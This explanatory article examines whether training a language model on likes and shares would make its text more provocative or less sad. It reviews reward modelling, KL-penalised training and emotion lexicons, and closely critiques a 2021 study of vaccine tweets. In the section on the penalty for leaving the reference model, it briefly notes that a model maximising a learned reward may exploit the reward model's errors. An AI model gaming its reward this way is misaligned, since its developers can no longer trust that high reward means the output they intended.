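# Likes and Shares as a Reward Signal: What Training on Engagement Would Do to the Emotional Tone of Generated Text

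## How likes, shares and clicks become a training signal

A language model is a program that writes by assigning probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers usually train one in two stages, first on a very large body of writing and then on some measure of which outputs people prefer. Paid raters often supply that measure. Social media platforms log what readers do, which gives a rougher measure but much more data. An engagement signal is a recorded action by a reader, such as a like, share, click, reply, rating or continued conversation. Likes and thumbs-up express endorsement, so they are approval signals. Shares, retweets and boosts pass a text on to other people, so they are circulation signals.

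Likes and shares can measure different reactions. A 2021 study of tweets about vaccines reported that people shared posts containing joy, sadness and disgust, but liked sad posts less. If a developer used likes and shares like these to reward a language model, would the model become provocative, and would it start to avoid sadness?

Both outcomes need measurable definitions. Provocative text attacks, insults or stirs anger or disgust more than its subject requires. Sad-averse text contains less sadness than its subject or the request calls for. An angry report of a massacre is therefore not necessarily provocative, and a cheerful birthday message is not sad-averse. To test for both outcomes, researchers can give the same requests to the model before training on the reward (the reference model) and after it, then score both sets of answers for insult, anger, disgust and sadness.

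Human writing is a useful extra baseline because language models already differ from people in emotional tone. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, had four models continue or answer Twitter and Reddit posts about climate change. The models tended to replace anger, disgust, fear and sadness with a neutral tone or even joy. When Google's Gemma continued the posts, it preserved the emotion in only 34% of the angry ones and 38% of the fearful ones. Such a model may seem to avoid sadness compared with human writers even before it is trained on likes, so a claim about the effect of likes has to rest on the comparison with the reference model.

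### From a post to a reward

The number of likes and reposts a post gets depends on the author's following and the hour of posting as well as the words. Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, adjusted for this on X, Bluesky and Mastodon by taking the logarithm of each count and removing the part that follower numbers, hour, weekday and month could predict. The remainder measures how much better or worse the post did than expected for an account of that size at that time.

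The adjustment is incomplete, as Törnberg acknowledges, because follower counts do not show how a platform ranked the post. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers on Bluesky, reports that a post's position strongly affects how often users like or repost it. If a ranking system places angry posts higher, angry wording will look popular even where readers are indifferent to anger.

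The next step is a reward model, which predicts how much reward a text would receive. Törnberg trained RoBERTa, a small language model suited to scoring text, to predict adjusted engagement from the words of a post alone, holding back about a tenth of the posts for testing. On those posts, the correlation between predicted and actual values ranged from 0.24 to 0.59, depending on the platform and the signal. Wording therefore helps predict engagement but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

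Comparing texts in pairs avoids much of the adjusting. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used advertisements that Meta had run in several versions, with the same image and the same targeting but different body text. The version with more clicks per view counted as the winner. The team then fitted a reward model under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a standard way to turn scores into chances of winning:

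P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Equal rewards give each text an even chance, and as the gap widens, the chance of the text with the higher reward rises towards certainty. The team also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but this version ranked similar advertisements less accurately.

### Three ways to use the reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring texts become more probable. These steps repeat many times. They no longer use the posts that readers saw, and the model can move towards texts that no person has written, as long as the reward model scores them well. Jiang and colleagues trained Meta's advertising model this way. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a project to do something similar with real likes,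 reposts and replies from Bluesky, though its comparisons with other methods were still being planned.

Fine-tuning on winning texts is simpler. It keeps the popular texts, discards the others and trains the model to imitate what is left. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) analyses the case where a model's own drafts compete in pairs and the model then imitates the winners. The training target is each draft's old probability multiplied by its average chance of beating another draft, then rescaled. The resulting change is mild, because the new model's win rate against its former self is one half plus twice the variance of those chances, which is at most two thirds. Imitating popular posts by human authors is messier, since the model also picks up whatever else popular authors have in common, such as their subjects.

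A developer can also leave the model unchanged, generate several drafts and use the reward model to choose one, which is called best-of-n sampling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the chosen draft beats an ordinary one at most n/(n+1) of the time, or at most eight times in nine with eight drafts. Törnberg used a reward model to choose among rewrites in eight styles, but specified the styles in advance, including "angry" and "conflictual". Without such instructions, a model might write eight drafts without an angry one among them.

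### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Reinforcement learning can push much harder, and it can push in silly directions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual reason for restraint: a model that maximises a learned reward and nothing else may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

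KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over texts that the new model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each text's probability under the new model and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the new model concentrates on texts that the reference model would seldom write. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and so controls the optimisation pressure, which is how far training may move the model in pursuit of reward.

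This problem has an exact solution, which Beirami and colleagues state as

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The request is x and a possible answer is y. The reference model gives that answer the probability π_ref(y | x), and the ideally trained model gives it π\*(y | x). The reward is r(x, y), and exp is the exponential function. The ideally trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to (∝) the reference model's probability times exp(reward / β). Dividing by a constant makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one.

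*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines by differentiating the quantity above with respect to the probability of each text, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, and setting the result to zero. The logarithm of the new probability then equals the logarithm of the old one, plus reward / β, plus a constant that is the same for every text. Exponentiating gives the formula. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature, and Dymetman (2026) observes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

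For two answers to the same request, the constant cancels, and training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by exp((r₁ − r₂) / β). A reward gap of 0.1 therefore raises the odds by about a tenth when β is 1 and about 22,000-fold when β is 0.01. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the extreme case for rewards that are either zero or one. Once β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the reference model, and training tends towards a model that produces only a few outputs.

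Studies of human readers usually report something like an emotion coefficient, the estimated change in an engagement signal associated with more of one emotion in a text. These coefficients are often small, but because of the formula, the resulting change in a model need not be.

It also implies that answers compete only with other answers to the same request. The reference model gives almost no probability to a jolly eulogy when asked for a eulogy. If sadness slightly lowered the reward, training with a moderate β would shift probability towards the less mournful of the ordinary eulogies. Jolly ones would become likely only if β were very small.

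This describes the ideal end of training, which real training often doesn't reach. Zhang and Ranganath trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters with values of β from 1 down to 0.001 and found that smaller values did not reliably bring more wins. How well the optimisation had gone predicted the result better than β did. A small β therefore permits a large shift from the reference model but doesn't guarantee one. Best-of-n allows only a smaller shift, because its divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.2 for eight drafts.

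### Measuring the emotion in a text

Psychologists commonly rate emotions on a few numerical scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activating it is, from calm to excited. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) traces this scheme to Charles Osgood's work on the meaning of words in the 1950s and James Russell's later work on emotion. Many versions add dominance, the sense of being in control. Sadness is unpleasant and usually calm. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) gives it a valence of −0.90 and an arousal of −0.42. Anger is just as clearly unpleasant, but highly activating. Word ratings only partly fit this pattern, since sad words have lower average arousal than words of anger and fear but higher than words of joy, according to the survey *Computational Storytelling and Emotions* (2022).

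The two scales lead to different predictions. If readers reward arousal, a model trained on their reactions should drift towards anger and away from quiet sadness, becoming both provocative and sad-averse. If they reward pleasantness, anger and sadness should both decline, leaving the model sad-averse and rather bland. Neither account fully fits the vaccine tweets, in which people shared joy, sadness and disgust.

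The oldest way to measure emotion in text is a word list. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, described in *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), records whether each of about 14,000 English words is associated with each of eight emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), a study of how language models portray disability, used the lexicon in the usual way, counting each listed word under every emotion linked to it, calculating each emotion's share in a post and averaging over the posts. Anyone can check such a count, but it will score "not sad at all" as sad.

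A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, can take the rest of the sentence into account, but it is limited by the supply of examples. A common source is GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions plus neutral. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that 36,308 of its training comments have exactly one label, of which 12,823 are neutral and 39 express grief. A classifier trained on so few examples of grief is probably unreliable for judging whether a language model has stopped expressing it.

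*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested word lists, classifiers and language models on more than a million posts whose authors had tagged their own mood. All three kinds of tool made more errors on posts by men. In 48% of the combinations of tool and mood, a difference in the authors' gender alone could change the measured amount of emotion by more than a tenth. Similarly, if training changes a model's style, the tool may register a change in emotion that a reader would not notice.

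These tools also measure the emotion that a text expresses, whereas a like or a share comes from a reader who feels something. *EmoBank* (2022), a collection of sentences with emotion ratings, scores the writer's emotion and the reader's separately. The two can differ widely, and so can the emotions of two readers. *Computational Storytelling and Emotions* gives the example of a headline about Italy beating France in a World Cup final, which is good or bad news depending on which team the reader supports. In *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 81 adults to rate their responses to 39 literary excerpts, passage by passage. The median reliability of the averaged ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.53 for valence and only 0.26 for arousal.

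Provocative text is hard to define in a way that can be measured reliably. A classifier can find insults, but a calmly worded sentence can also enrage people. Detecting that requires asking readers how stirred up they feel, which is the judgment they agree on least.

### What the prediction depends on

The argument from the vaccine tweets to a provocative or sad-averse model has four steps, and the first is that the emotion causes the engagement. Sad posts about vaccines may differ from the others in subject or author, and readers may be reacting to that. Törnberg states that the reward models in his study do not estimate the causal effect of particular wording. A reward model will use a correlation whether or not it is causal. If sadness mostly comes with reports of deaths, a language model trained on likes might learn to avoid the subject of death without changing its tone.

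The reward also has to capture the emotion's effect. The reward model of Jiang and colleagues picked the better advertisement in about 57% of unseen pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that noisy could miss a weak effect of sadness. The developer's choice of signal matters too. The vaccine tweets suggest that sadness reduces likes but increases shares, so a reward that adds the two together could rise or fall with sadness.

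Training must also exploit the effect, and whether it does depends on β and on what else earns reward. Emotion may not be the easiest way to raise the reward. Meta's model, for example, tended to write advertisements that were too long, so the team added a separate penalty for length.

Last, the model's readers have to respond as the readers in the studies did. People on Twitter see tweets they did not ask for, and they like or share them where others can see. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter of condolence has chosen a sad subject and reads the answer alone. That person may well give a low rating to a draft that is too cheerful, and retweet counts for vaccine posts are of little use in predicting that.

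## The 2021 study of vaccine tweets behind the claim

The claim that people share joy, sadness and disgust but like sad posts less comes from a paper on a broader subject, *Cognitive networks identify the content of English and Italian popular posts* (Stella, Vitevitch and Botta, 2021). The researchers studied how widely read tweets presented COVID-19 vaccines in the winter when the first doses arrived. They mapped the words surrounding "vaccine", compared tweets that pictured people with and without face masks, and followed the loss of trust in Italy after several European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. Their comparison of retweets and likes takes up one short subsection and one sentence of the abstract.

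### The tweets

The team gathered 1,962 English and 2,413 Italian tweets about vaccines between 10 December 2020 and 17 January 2021, and later about 400 tweets on AstraZeneca for a separate analysis. They took only tweets that Twitter itself flagged as popular. The journal version of the paper, Stella, Vitevitch and Botta (2022), *Cognitive Networks Extract Insights on COVID-19 Vaccines*, explains that the flag picked out tweets with more views than the median over a certain period, so a tweet could qualify with fairly few likes or retweets. The two languages differ greatly in scale:

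| | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 1,962 | 2,413 |
| Median likes | 4,210 | 215 |
| Mean likes | 19,800 | 920 |
| Range of likes | 20 to 495,120 | 6 to 12,359 |
| Median retweets | 897 | 48 |
| Mean retweets | 3,300 | 150 |
| Range of retweets | 13 to 57,821 | 2 to 2,043 |

Within each language, the team split the tweets at the median number of retweets, then split the same tweets at the median number of likes. An English tweet with 4,000 likes falls in the "less liked" half, and one with 1,000 retweets and 3,000 likes counts as highly retweeted but less liked.

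### The emotion score

The emotions come from the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which Mohammad and Turney (2013) describe in *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon*. They built it by paying people online four cents a word to answer questions such as how strongly "startle" is associated with sadness. They asked five people about each word and used the majority answer.

Before looking up any words, Stella and colleagues turned the tweets' emojis and hashtags into ordinary words and reduced words to their stems, so that "loving" and "love" count as one. They also replaced negated words with their opposites, which should stop "not sad" from counting as sad.

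They then counted the words linked to a given emotion and asked whether the number was unusually high. For comparison, a program drew the same number of emotional words at random from the lexicon, counted how many carried the emotion, and repeated this 500 times. The score is

z = (actual count − average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts

A z-score above 1.96 counts as an excess of that emotion. This is a conventional threshold, since random draws fall more than 1.96 standard deviations above or below their average about 5% of the time.

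In an invented example, a group of tweets contains 100 emotional words, 31 of them sad. Among the terms that Mohammad and Turney describe, 54% carry at least one emotion and 12% carry sadness, so about 22% of the emotional words are sad. Random draws of 100 emotional words would contain about 22 sad ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. The score is (31 − 22.2) / 4.2, or about 2.1, which counts as an excess. With 30 sad words, the score would be about 1.9, too low to count as an excess.

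The z-score also depends on how much text there is. If 28% of the emotional words are sad, z is about 1.4 for 100 emotional words and about 2.8 for 400, so the same share of sad words counts as an excess only in the larger group. A z-score therefore can't replace an emotion coefficient.

The team defined the score for the words linked to a chosen concept, such as "vaccine", in a network where each word appears once, however many tweets contain it. They do not explain how they applied the score to the halves of the sample. If they used the same kind of network, a sad word found in 200 tweets counted no more than a sad word found in one. The score would then describe the range of sad vocabulary in each half better than the sadness of a typical tweet.

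The other detail concerns low scores. *How to predict creativity ratings* treats a z-score below −1.96 as a deficit.

*How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives* (2026) applies the same kind of score to stories. The diagrams by Stella and colleagues highlight only emotions that are unusually common, so an emotion that isn't highlighted may be about as common as usual or unusually rare.

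### Results in English and Italian

Highly retweeted English tweets had an excess of joy, sadness and disgust, while the less retweeted half had no excess of any of the three. Trust and anticipation were high in every group, as one might expect from tweets about a vaccine people were waiting for. For likes, the pattern for sadness reversed, with an excess only in the less liked half. In Italian, Stella and colleagues found only a small difference in joy.

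They conclude that English-speaking users tend not to like sad content but still retweet it. They explain the retweets by combining two ideas, neither of which the study tests: joy is a high-arousal emotion, and disgust and sadness are negative emotions that make people averse to risk.

The contrast between retweets and likes depends on only part of the sample. Tweets above both medians are in both the highly retweeted half and the highly liked half, so they cannot make one half sadder than the other. The difference must come from tweets that were above one median and below the other. Popular tweets usually collect both likes and retweets, so this group may be small, but the paper doesn't give its size.

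The results section of the journal version keeps the main finding, an excess of joy, sadness and disgust in highly retweeted English tweets, but omits the sentences on likes and on Italian tweets. The abstract and discussion still state that sadness goes with fewer likes. Someone who reads only the journal version could easily miss that the same analysis found almost nothing in the Italian sample, which was larger. The journal version also gives the first day of collection as 12 October 2020. This is probably 10 December with the day and month swapped, since the abstract still has December.

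### How much the comparison can show

Finding an excess in one half but not the other does not show that the halves differ. In the invented example, 31 sad words counted as an excess and 30 did not. Testing for a difference would mean comparing the halves directly. If they were independent and had equal numbers of emotional words, their z-scores would need to differ by about 2.8 to pass the usual 5% threshold. Stella and colleagues report no such test and give no effect sizes in their text.

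They also looked at 64 scores, covering eight emotions, two halves, two signals and two languages. One or two of these would show an excess by chance even if every group used emotional words at random, and the paper describes no correction for this. Chance is a less likely explanation for the three emotions that crossed the threshold together in the highly retweeted half, although some words count towards both sadness and disgust. The finding on likes is less reliable because it concerns one emotion in one language.

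The choice of popular tweets could also create a pattern by itself. Suppose officials with millions of followers write mostly cheerful tweets about vaccines, while ordinary users write most of the sad ones. An official's tweet can get enough views to enter the sample with few retweets, but an ordinary user's tweet needs many. Sad tweets in the sample could then have more retweets than cheerful ones, even if readers were indifferent to tone.

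Adjusting for follower numbers, as Törnberg did, would help rule this out, but Stella and colleagues did not adjust for author or audience in these comparisons. They also recorded likes and retweets when they collected the tweets, so newer tweets had less time to gather them.

Subject matter is another possible explanation. In the English tweets, "worker" was linked to words including "funeral", "suffer", "severe" and "vulnerable", and the team reads these tweets as arguing that exposed workers needed the vaccine. People who retweeted them may have been supporting that demand, and might have retweeted a less emotional version just as readily. The team nevertheless uses causal language in its discussion, writing that disgust "can amplify content sharing" and that sadness "inhibits endorsement". When discussing face masks elsewhere in the paper, the team warns that co-occurrence does not imply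 causation, and that warning applies here too.

### Errors in the word list

The lexicon also has problems. Mohammad and Turney measured how well their annotators agreed, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores were 0.39 for sadness and anger, 0.36 for joy and 0.31 for disgust. They call this fair, and note that the measure may understate agreement when most words carry no emotion.

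Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021) reviewed the list in *Hell Hath No Fury?* and found many doubtful entries. The word "case" counts as fear and sadness, even when it just means an occurrence. A tweet with the latest number of COVID-19 cases in the winter of 2020 could therefore add to the sadness score without expressing any sadness. If people retweeted case numbers more often than they liked them, the result would look like a preference for sharing sadness.

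*The shifting landscape of vaccine discourse*, a study of vaccine posts on X over a decade, guards against part of this problem.

 

*The shifting landscape of vaccine discourse* removed the words for vaccines and for physical and mental illness from the same lexicon before scoring any posts, because the subject alone would make those words frequent. Stella and colleagues do not describe doing this. The subject affects both halves of their sample, so it cannot explain the whole difference, but it could explain part of it if one half talked more about illness than the other.

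Even the simpler distinction between positive and negative is difficult for this lexicon. In *Using COVID-19 Vaccine Attitudes Found in Tweets to Predict Vaccine Perceptions*, researchers sorted 1,000 tweets about the vaccines by hand, and the lexicon agreed with them on 73.4%. Separating disgust from sadness or anger is harder still. Zad and colleagues tried the lexicon on sentences from fairy tales, in a system that detected six emotions. The system was right 74% of the time when it labelled a sentence as joyful, 63% for sadness, and less than 10% for disgust. Few of the sentences expressed disgust, which makes a low figure more likely, but disgust is the emotion that matters most for predicting provocative text.

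### One subject, one winter

All the tweets in the comparison are about vaccines, and the team collected them in under six weeks. Sharing a sad tweet could have an unusual practical purpose in that period, because news of deaths was also a reason to get vaccinated. The data doesn't show whether people treat sad tweets about football or divorce the same way.

The Italian tweets are the study's only internal check on the English pattern, and they do not reproduce it. The team used an automatic translation of the lexicon, which may have made the measurement of emotions less precise. The difference may also come from the far smaller audiences for Italian tweets, which had a median of 48 retweets, or from Italian readers reacting differently. It is unclear from the study which explanation is right, so developers should hesitate to assume that the English result holds for readers in general.

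*Emotional profiling and cognitive networks* (Semeraro, Vilella and colleagues, 2022), a later study that Stella co-authored, also found that emotion and likes do not always vary together in Italian. It examined 5,745 news articles about vaccines. Mainstream outlets wrote about vaccines with more trust and anticipation and less disgust than expected by chance, while alternative outlets showed no such pattern. Average likes per post did not differ detectably between the two groups on either Facebook or Twitter. Because the study compared types of outlet, it could have missed an effect of emotion on likes for individual articles.

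### What a reward based on these tweets would favour

Taken at face value, the English results imply that a reward for shares would favour sadness, while a reward for likes would disfavour it. The reward for shares would also favour joy, so it would push a model towards more emotional writing of several kinds.

A developer who added the raw counts together would mostly be rewarding likes, because there are more of them. Suppose, for illustration, that extra sadness reduced an English tweet's likes by 5%. At the median of 4,210 likes, the tweet would lose about 210, and sadness would have to raise retweets by about 23% from their median of 897 to make up for it. Putting likes and retweets on a common scale would give retweets more influence, and using separate reward models would keep the two effects separate. But the study gives only the direction of each effect. Without the size, neither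 approach would let anyone calculate the reward gap between a sad text and a less sad one, or how far training would shift the odds between them.

Stella and colleagues compared tweets with different messages, some about funerals and others about the arrival of doses, but training compares a model's answers only with other answers to the same request. Researchers would therefore need to know how readers respond to a sadder and a less sad version of the same message.

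The evidence that training on engagement would make text more provocative is weaker than the evidence that it would make text avoid sadness. The team does not report anger among the emotions driving retweets, even though its method detected an excess of anger in the words around "vaccine" across the English tweets as a whole. For likes, the team describes a difference only in sadness. The case for a provocative model therefore rests only on the link between disgust and retweets.

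Disgust without anger is also an odd sign of provocation. When Mohammad and Turney checked their annotators' answers against an older list of emotion words, the annotators had linked 53% of its anger words to disgust as well. Tweets full of insults and outrage would therefore probably raise both scores. An excess of disgust alone could come from such tweets if anger fell just short of the threshold, but it could equally come from complaints about wasted doses or descriptions of side effects. A model that learned to write more of these complaints or descriptions would not necessarily be provocative, since a report on wasted vaccines may call for some disgust.

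## What other studies of emotion and engagement found

None of the studies compared here found the whole pattern seen in the vaccine tweets, where people shared joyful, sad and disgusted tweets more and liked sad ones less. The studies covered newspaper articles, advertisements, election news and pandemic science, and their results differ on whether sadness makes people share more or less.

### Eight comparisons

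The studies did not all measure the same thing when they measured emotion. Some counted emotion words. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Emotions in Online Content Diffusion*, followed 387,486 articles through WeChat, China's largest social network, and scored them with a list of 28,969 Chinese emotion words. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, scored headlines from the clickbait website Upworthy with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which the vaccine-tweet study also used.

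*The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* (Luo, Yang and Teo, 2022) used a classifier to label each of 243,567 tweets about pandemic research with its strongest emotion, or as neutral. *The Role of Emotions in Propagating Brands in Social Networks* (Hochreiter and Waldhauser, 2014) also used a classifier to score 32,409 posts for emotion, all by 156 brands on Google+, Google's former social network.

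In *Emotional content and sharing on Facebook*, Paletz, Johns and colleagues had native speakers judge the emotions in Polish and Lithuanian posts, including their pictures and videos. The project's data record, *Emotions in Polish and Lithuanian Social Media*, lists 3,659 Polish and 1,946 Lithuanian posts. The judges looked for more than 20 emotions, according to Maryland Today's *A Grin Emoji for Advance in Predicting Viral Facebook Posts*, an article from the researchers' university.

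Researchers can also measure the reader's emotion instead of the text's. For *Do Facial Expressions Predict Ad Sharing?*, McDuff and Berger (2019) recorded 2,106 people through their webcams as they watched advertisements. Software checked the recordings for smiles, wrinkled noses (a common sign of disgust) and lowered lip corners (a common sign of sadness). On Facebook, readers can report a feeling themselves by clicking Sad, Angry or Love. Counts of these clicks exist for political articles that five Mexican news sites published during the 2018 election campaign.

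Most of these studies build on Berger and Milkman (2012), who examined which New York Times articles reached the newspaper's most-emailed list.

| Texts | Sample | Engagement signal | Sadness | Joy | Disgust | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | nearly 7,000 | most-emailed list | − | + (positive articles in general) | no figure | + |
| Mexican election news on Facebook | 16,852 articles | shares | +10% | −14% (Love) | not measured | +21% |
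| Polish and Lithuanian Facebook posts | over 4,000 | shares | + | − (happiness) | no figure | + |
| WeChat articles | 387,486 | number of people sharing | −3.1% | no clear link | no clear link | no clear link |
| COVID-19 science tweets | 243,567 | retweets in a week | −5%, could be chance | +26% | not measured | −20% |
| Google+ brand posts | 32,409 | reshares | −5% | −5% | −11% | +5% |
| Video advertisements | 2,106 viewers | stated willingness to share | −0.17 | +1.45 | +0.22 | not measured |
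| Upworthy headlines | 53,699 | clicks | +0.7% | −0.9% | not in main analysis | no clear effect |

The effect sizes are on different scales. The WeChat and Upworthy figures are for one standard deviation more of the emotion in the text, and the Mexican figures are for two standard deviations more of each reaction. The COVID-19 figures are relative to neutral tweets, and the Google+ figures are for one step in the classifier's score. The advertisement figure is the difference, on a five-point scale, between viewers making the expression throughout and never making it. Viewers smiled in only about 6% of video frames and wrinkled their noses in fewer than 0.5%, so the differences between real advertisements are much smaller.

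Sadness went with less sharing in four rows of the table and more in two, and it also went with more clicks in the one study that measured them. The results for joy are no more consistent. The results for advertisements are the closest to those for the vaccine tweets, since joy and disgust both went with more willingness to share, but sadness went with less.

Almost all these outcomes measure circulation, and none is a count of likes, but McDuff and Berger asked viewers how much they liked each advertisement. Viewers who showed disgust were more willing to share an advertisement but liked it less. Sadness had the same split between sharing and liking in the vaccine tweets. In the advertising study, however, viewers who looked sad were less willing to share an advertisement and also liked it less.

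### Why the results disagree

The effect of emotion on resharing varies widely by subject matter, even when the platform and the measure of emotion stay the same. On Google+, Hochreiter and Waldhauser estimated that a one-step rise in disgust multiplied reshares by 1.94 for sports brands and 1.75 for car makers, but by 0.73 for clothing. For anger, the multiplier ranged from 0.55 for electronics to 1.14 for cars. Some of this variation may be error. The classifier relies on keywords, which could mean different things in posts about trainers and posts about lipstick. They also used a Poisson model, which overstates certainty when a few posts get a huge number of reshares. Still, hardly any of the industries had an effect close to the average for disgust, which was −11%.

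The COVID-19 tweets differ in a similar way. Sad tweets about preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed, got 41% fewer retweets than neutral ones. Sad tweets about opinion pieces and letters in journals got 19% fewer. Luo and colleagues found no clear difference for peer-reviewed research articles. Only 2.6% of all the tweets were sad, so the estimates for sadness are much less certain than those for joy.

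The label "joy" covers several reactions that may have different effects. Maryland Today reports that in the Polish and Lithuanian posts, happiness was associated with fewer shares, while amusement, love, pride, admiration and wonder were associated with more. If a tool labels all of these as joy, the measured link between joy and sharing could be positive or negative, depending on how many of the posts are jokes. Among the COVID-19 tweets, the examples of joy include announcements that a drug seemed to help patients. People may have retweeted these for the news about the drug rather than the cheerful wording.

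How widely a text spreads also depends on who receives it. People who email an article choose the recipient, whereas a retweet goes to all of a user's followers. WeChat records who passed an article to whom, so Yu and colleagues could separate sharing between friends from sharing between acquaintances in group chats. Sad articles travelled more between friends. Articles passed between acquaintances tend to reach new groups of people, and this difference explained part of the smaller audience for sad articles. A reward model trained on audience size would penalize sad text for that smaller audience, even if readers were willing to send sad articles to people they trust.

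Choices in the analysis can also change the result. Texas McCombs' *Only Some Emotions Help Posts Go Viral*, an article about a later version of the WeChat study, reports that anger and joy reduce the spread of articles and that surprise increases it. The 2020 version, which used the same sample of 387,486 articles, found no clear link between any of these three emotions and the number of people sharing. In both versions, sadness reduces spread and anxiety and love increase it, so those results are more dependable.

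The Mexican result for sadness is less reliable. Each additional Sad reaction predicted more shares than each additional Angry one, although the number of Angry reactions varies so much more that they account for more of the overall difference. Most articles had no recorded shares, while one had 86,212. The statistical model behind these estimates ended up treating shares as far less variable than that, so its very narrow margins of error are not believable. An article that more people see will also get more of nearly everything, including Sad reactions and shares.

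### What the Upworthy experiments add

The comparisons of sharing all used texts that differed in subject, author or audience, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured. Upworthy's headline experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, and the website showed each one to randomly chosen visitors to see which got more clicks. Robertson and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with about 2.8 million clicks.

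Comparing headlines for one story is similar to how training compares a model's answers. Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. More sadness raised the click rate, while more joy or fear lowered it. The result for anger was too uncertain to tell a small effect from none.

The experiments assigned visitors to headlines at random, but the headlines could differ in more than their emotional words. A headline with a sad word may also be vaguer, or leave out the ending of the story. In one experiment, four headlines advertised a video of a girl answering questions about cartoon children. All four contained a negative word, but their click rates ranged from 0.66% for one that called the answer "incredibly troubling" to 1.10% for one ending "it still crushed me". The wording affected clicks in ways that a count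 of negative words does not measure.

Clicking is also private, unlike sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click on what they want to know but share what they want others to see them sharing. A reader could open a miserable story out of curiosity and then share a cheerful one. In that case, rewarding a model for clicks could make its text sadder than the reference model's, while rewarding it for the same readers' shares could make its text more cheerful.

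### The arousal theory of sharing

Berger and Milkman proposed that high-arousal emotions make people ready to act, and that sharing is an easy way to act. Later researchers have tested this explanation repeatedly. If it is right, anger, anxiety, awe and amusement should increase sharing, whether they are pleasant or not, and calm emotions such as sadness and contentment should do less. The emailed articles fitted this well. Articles that evoked anger or awe were more likely to make the most-emailed list, and articles that evoked sadness were less likely to.

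Pivecka, Ratzinger and Florack (2022), in *Emotions and virality*, tested the theory on tweets by the leaders of five Austrian parties. They asked 188 people which emotion each tweet was meant to stir up, and sorted the answers by valence and arousal. Tweets meant to stir up high-arousal emotions got 17% more retweets than those meant to stir up low-arousal ones. Retweets were 12% lower for negative emotions than for positive ones.

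The averages for separate emotions support the theory less well. Sad tweets averaged 27.9 retweets and angry ones 26.9, although anger is the more arousing emotion. Amusing tweets averaged 39.1, and grateful and contented ones about 24. The benefit of arousal in this sample seems to come largely from amusing tweets being retweeted more than grateful and contented ones. These averages are not conclusive, because they do not adjust for which politician wrote the tweet and only 100 of the 3,214 tweets were sad.

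A bigger problem for the theory is that emotions with similar arousal often have different effects. Anger and anxiety are both unpleasant and activating, yet on WeChat anxiety increased the number of people sharing by 4.2%, while anger had no clear effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that readers see anxious articles as careful and useful but angry ones as irrational. *All About Feelings?*, a study of 1,203 Facebook posts by British parties and their leaders during the Brexit referendum, found much more engagement with posts that appealed to anger, but no relationship between engagement and appeals to fear. Among the COVID-19 tweets, angry ones got fewer retweets, and fear made no difference.

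Luo and colleagues compare the theory with two alternatives. People may share pleasant things to look good, or they may pay more attention to bad news because it warns them of danger. The COVID-19 tweets support the first explanation, since joy was the only emotion associated with more retweets. Mexican election news supports the second, because negative articles got 36% more shares than other articles, while positive ones got no clear benefit. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports a similar preference in its title.

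Each explanation works for only some of the material. When Paletz and colleagues compared theories on their Polish and Lithuanian posts, models with many separate emotions predicted shares better than models that grouped emotions by broader characteristics, such as how positive or negative a post was.

Arousal may have some average effect on sharing, but it is a poor predictor of what a language model would learn from engagement. Training on engagement with the COVID-19 tweets would make a model less angry, whereas a developer who knew only that readers share high-arousal text could expect an angrier one.

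### Anger, outrage and opponents

Anger was mostly associated with more sharing in political material: the Mexican news, the Brexit posts, and the Polish and Lithuanian posts, many of which concerned public figures and organisations. The studies that didn't find this link mostly covered other subjects. People may share an angry post about a minister to show which side they are on, and may have little reason to share an angry post about a clinical trial.

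Whom a post is about may affect sharing more than the emotion it expresses. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* examined about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American politicians and news media. Posts about the opposing political side were more likely to be shared than posts about the author's own side. Using words for the other side was associated with an increase in shares 4.8 times as large as that associated with using negative emotional words.

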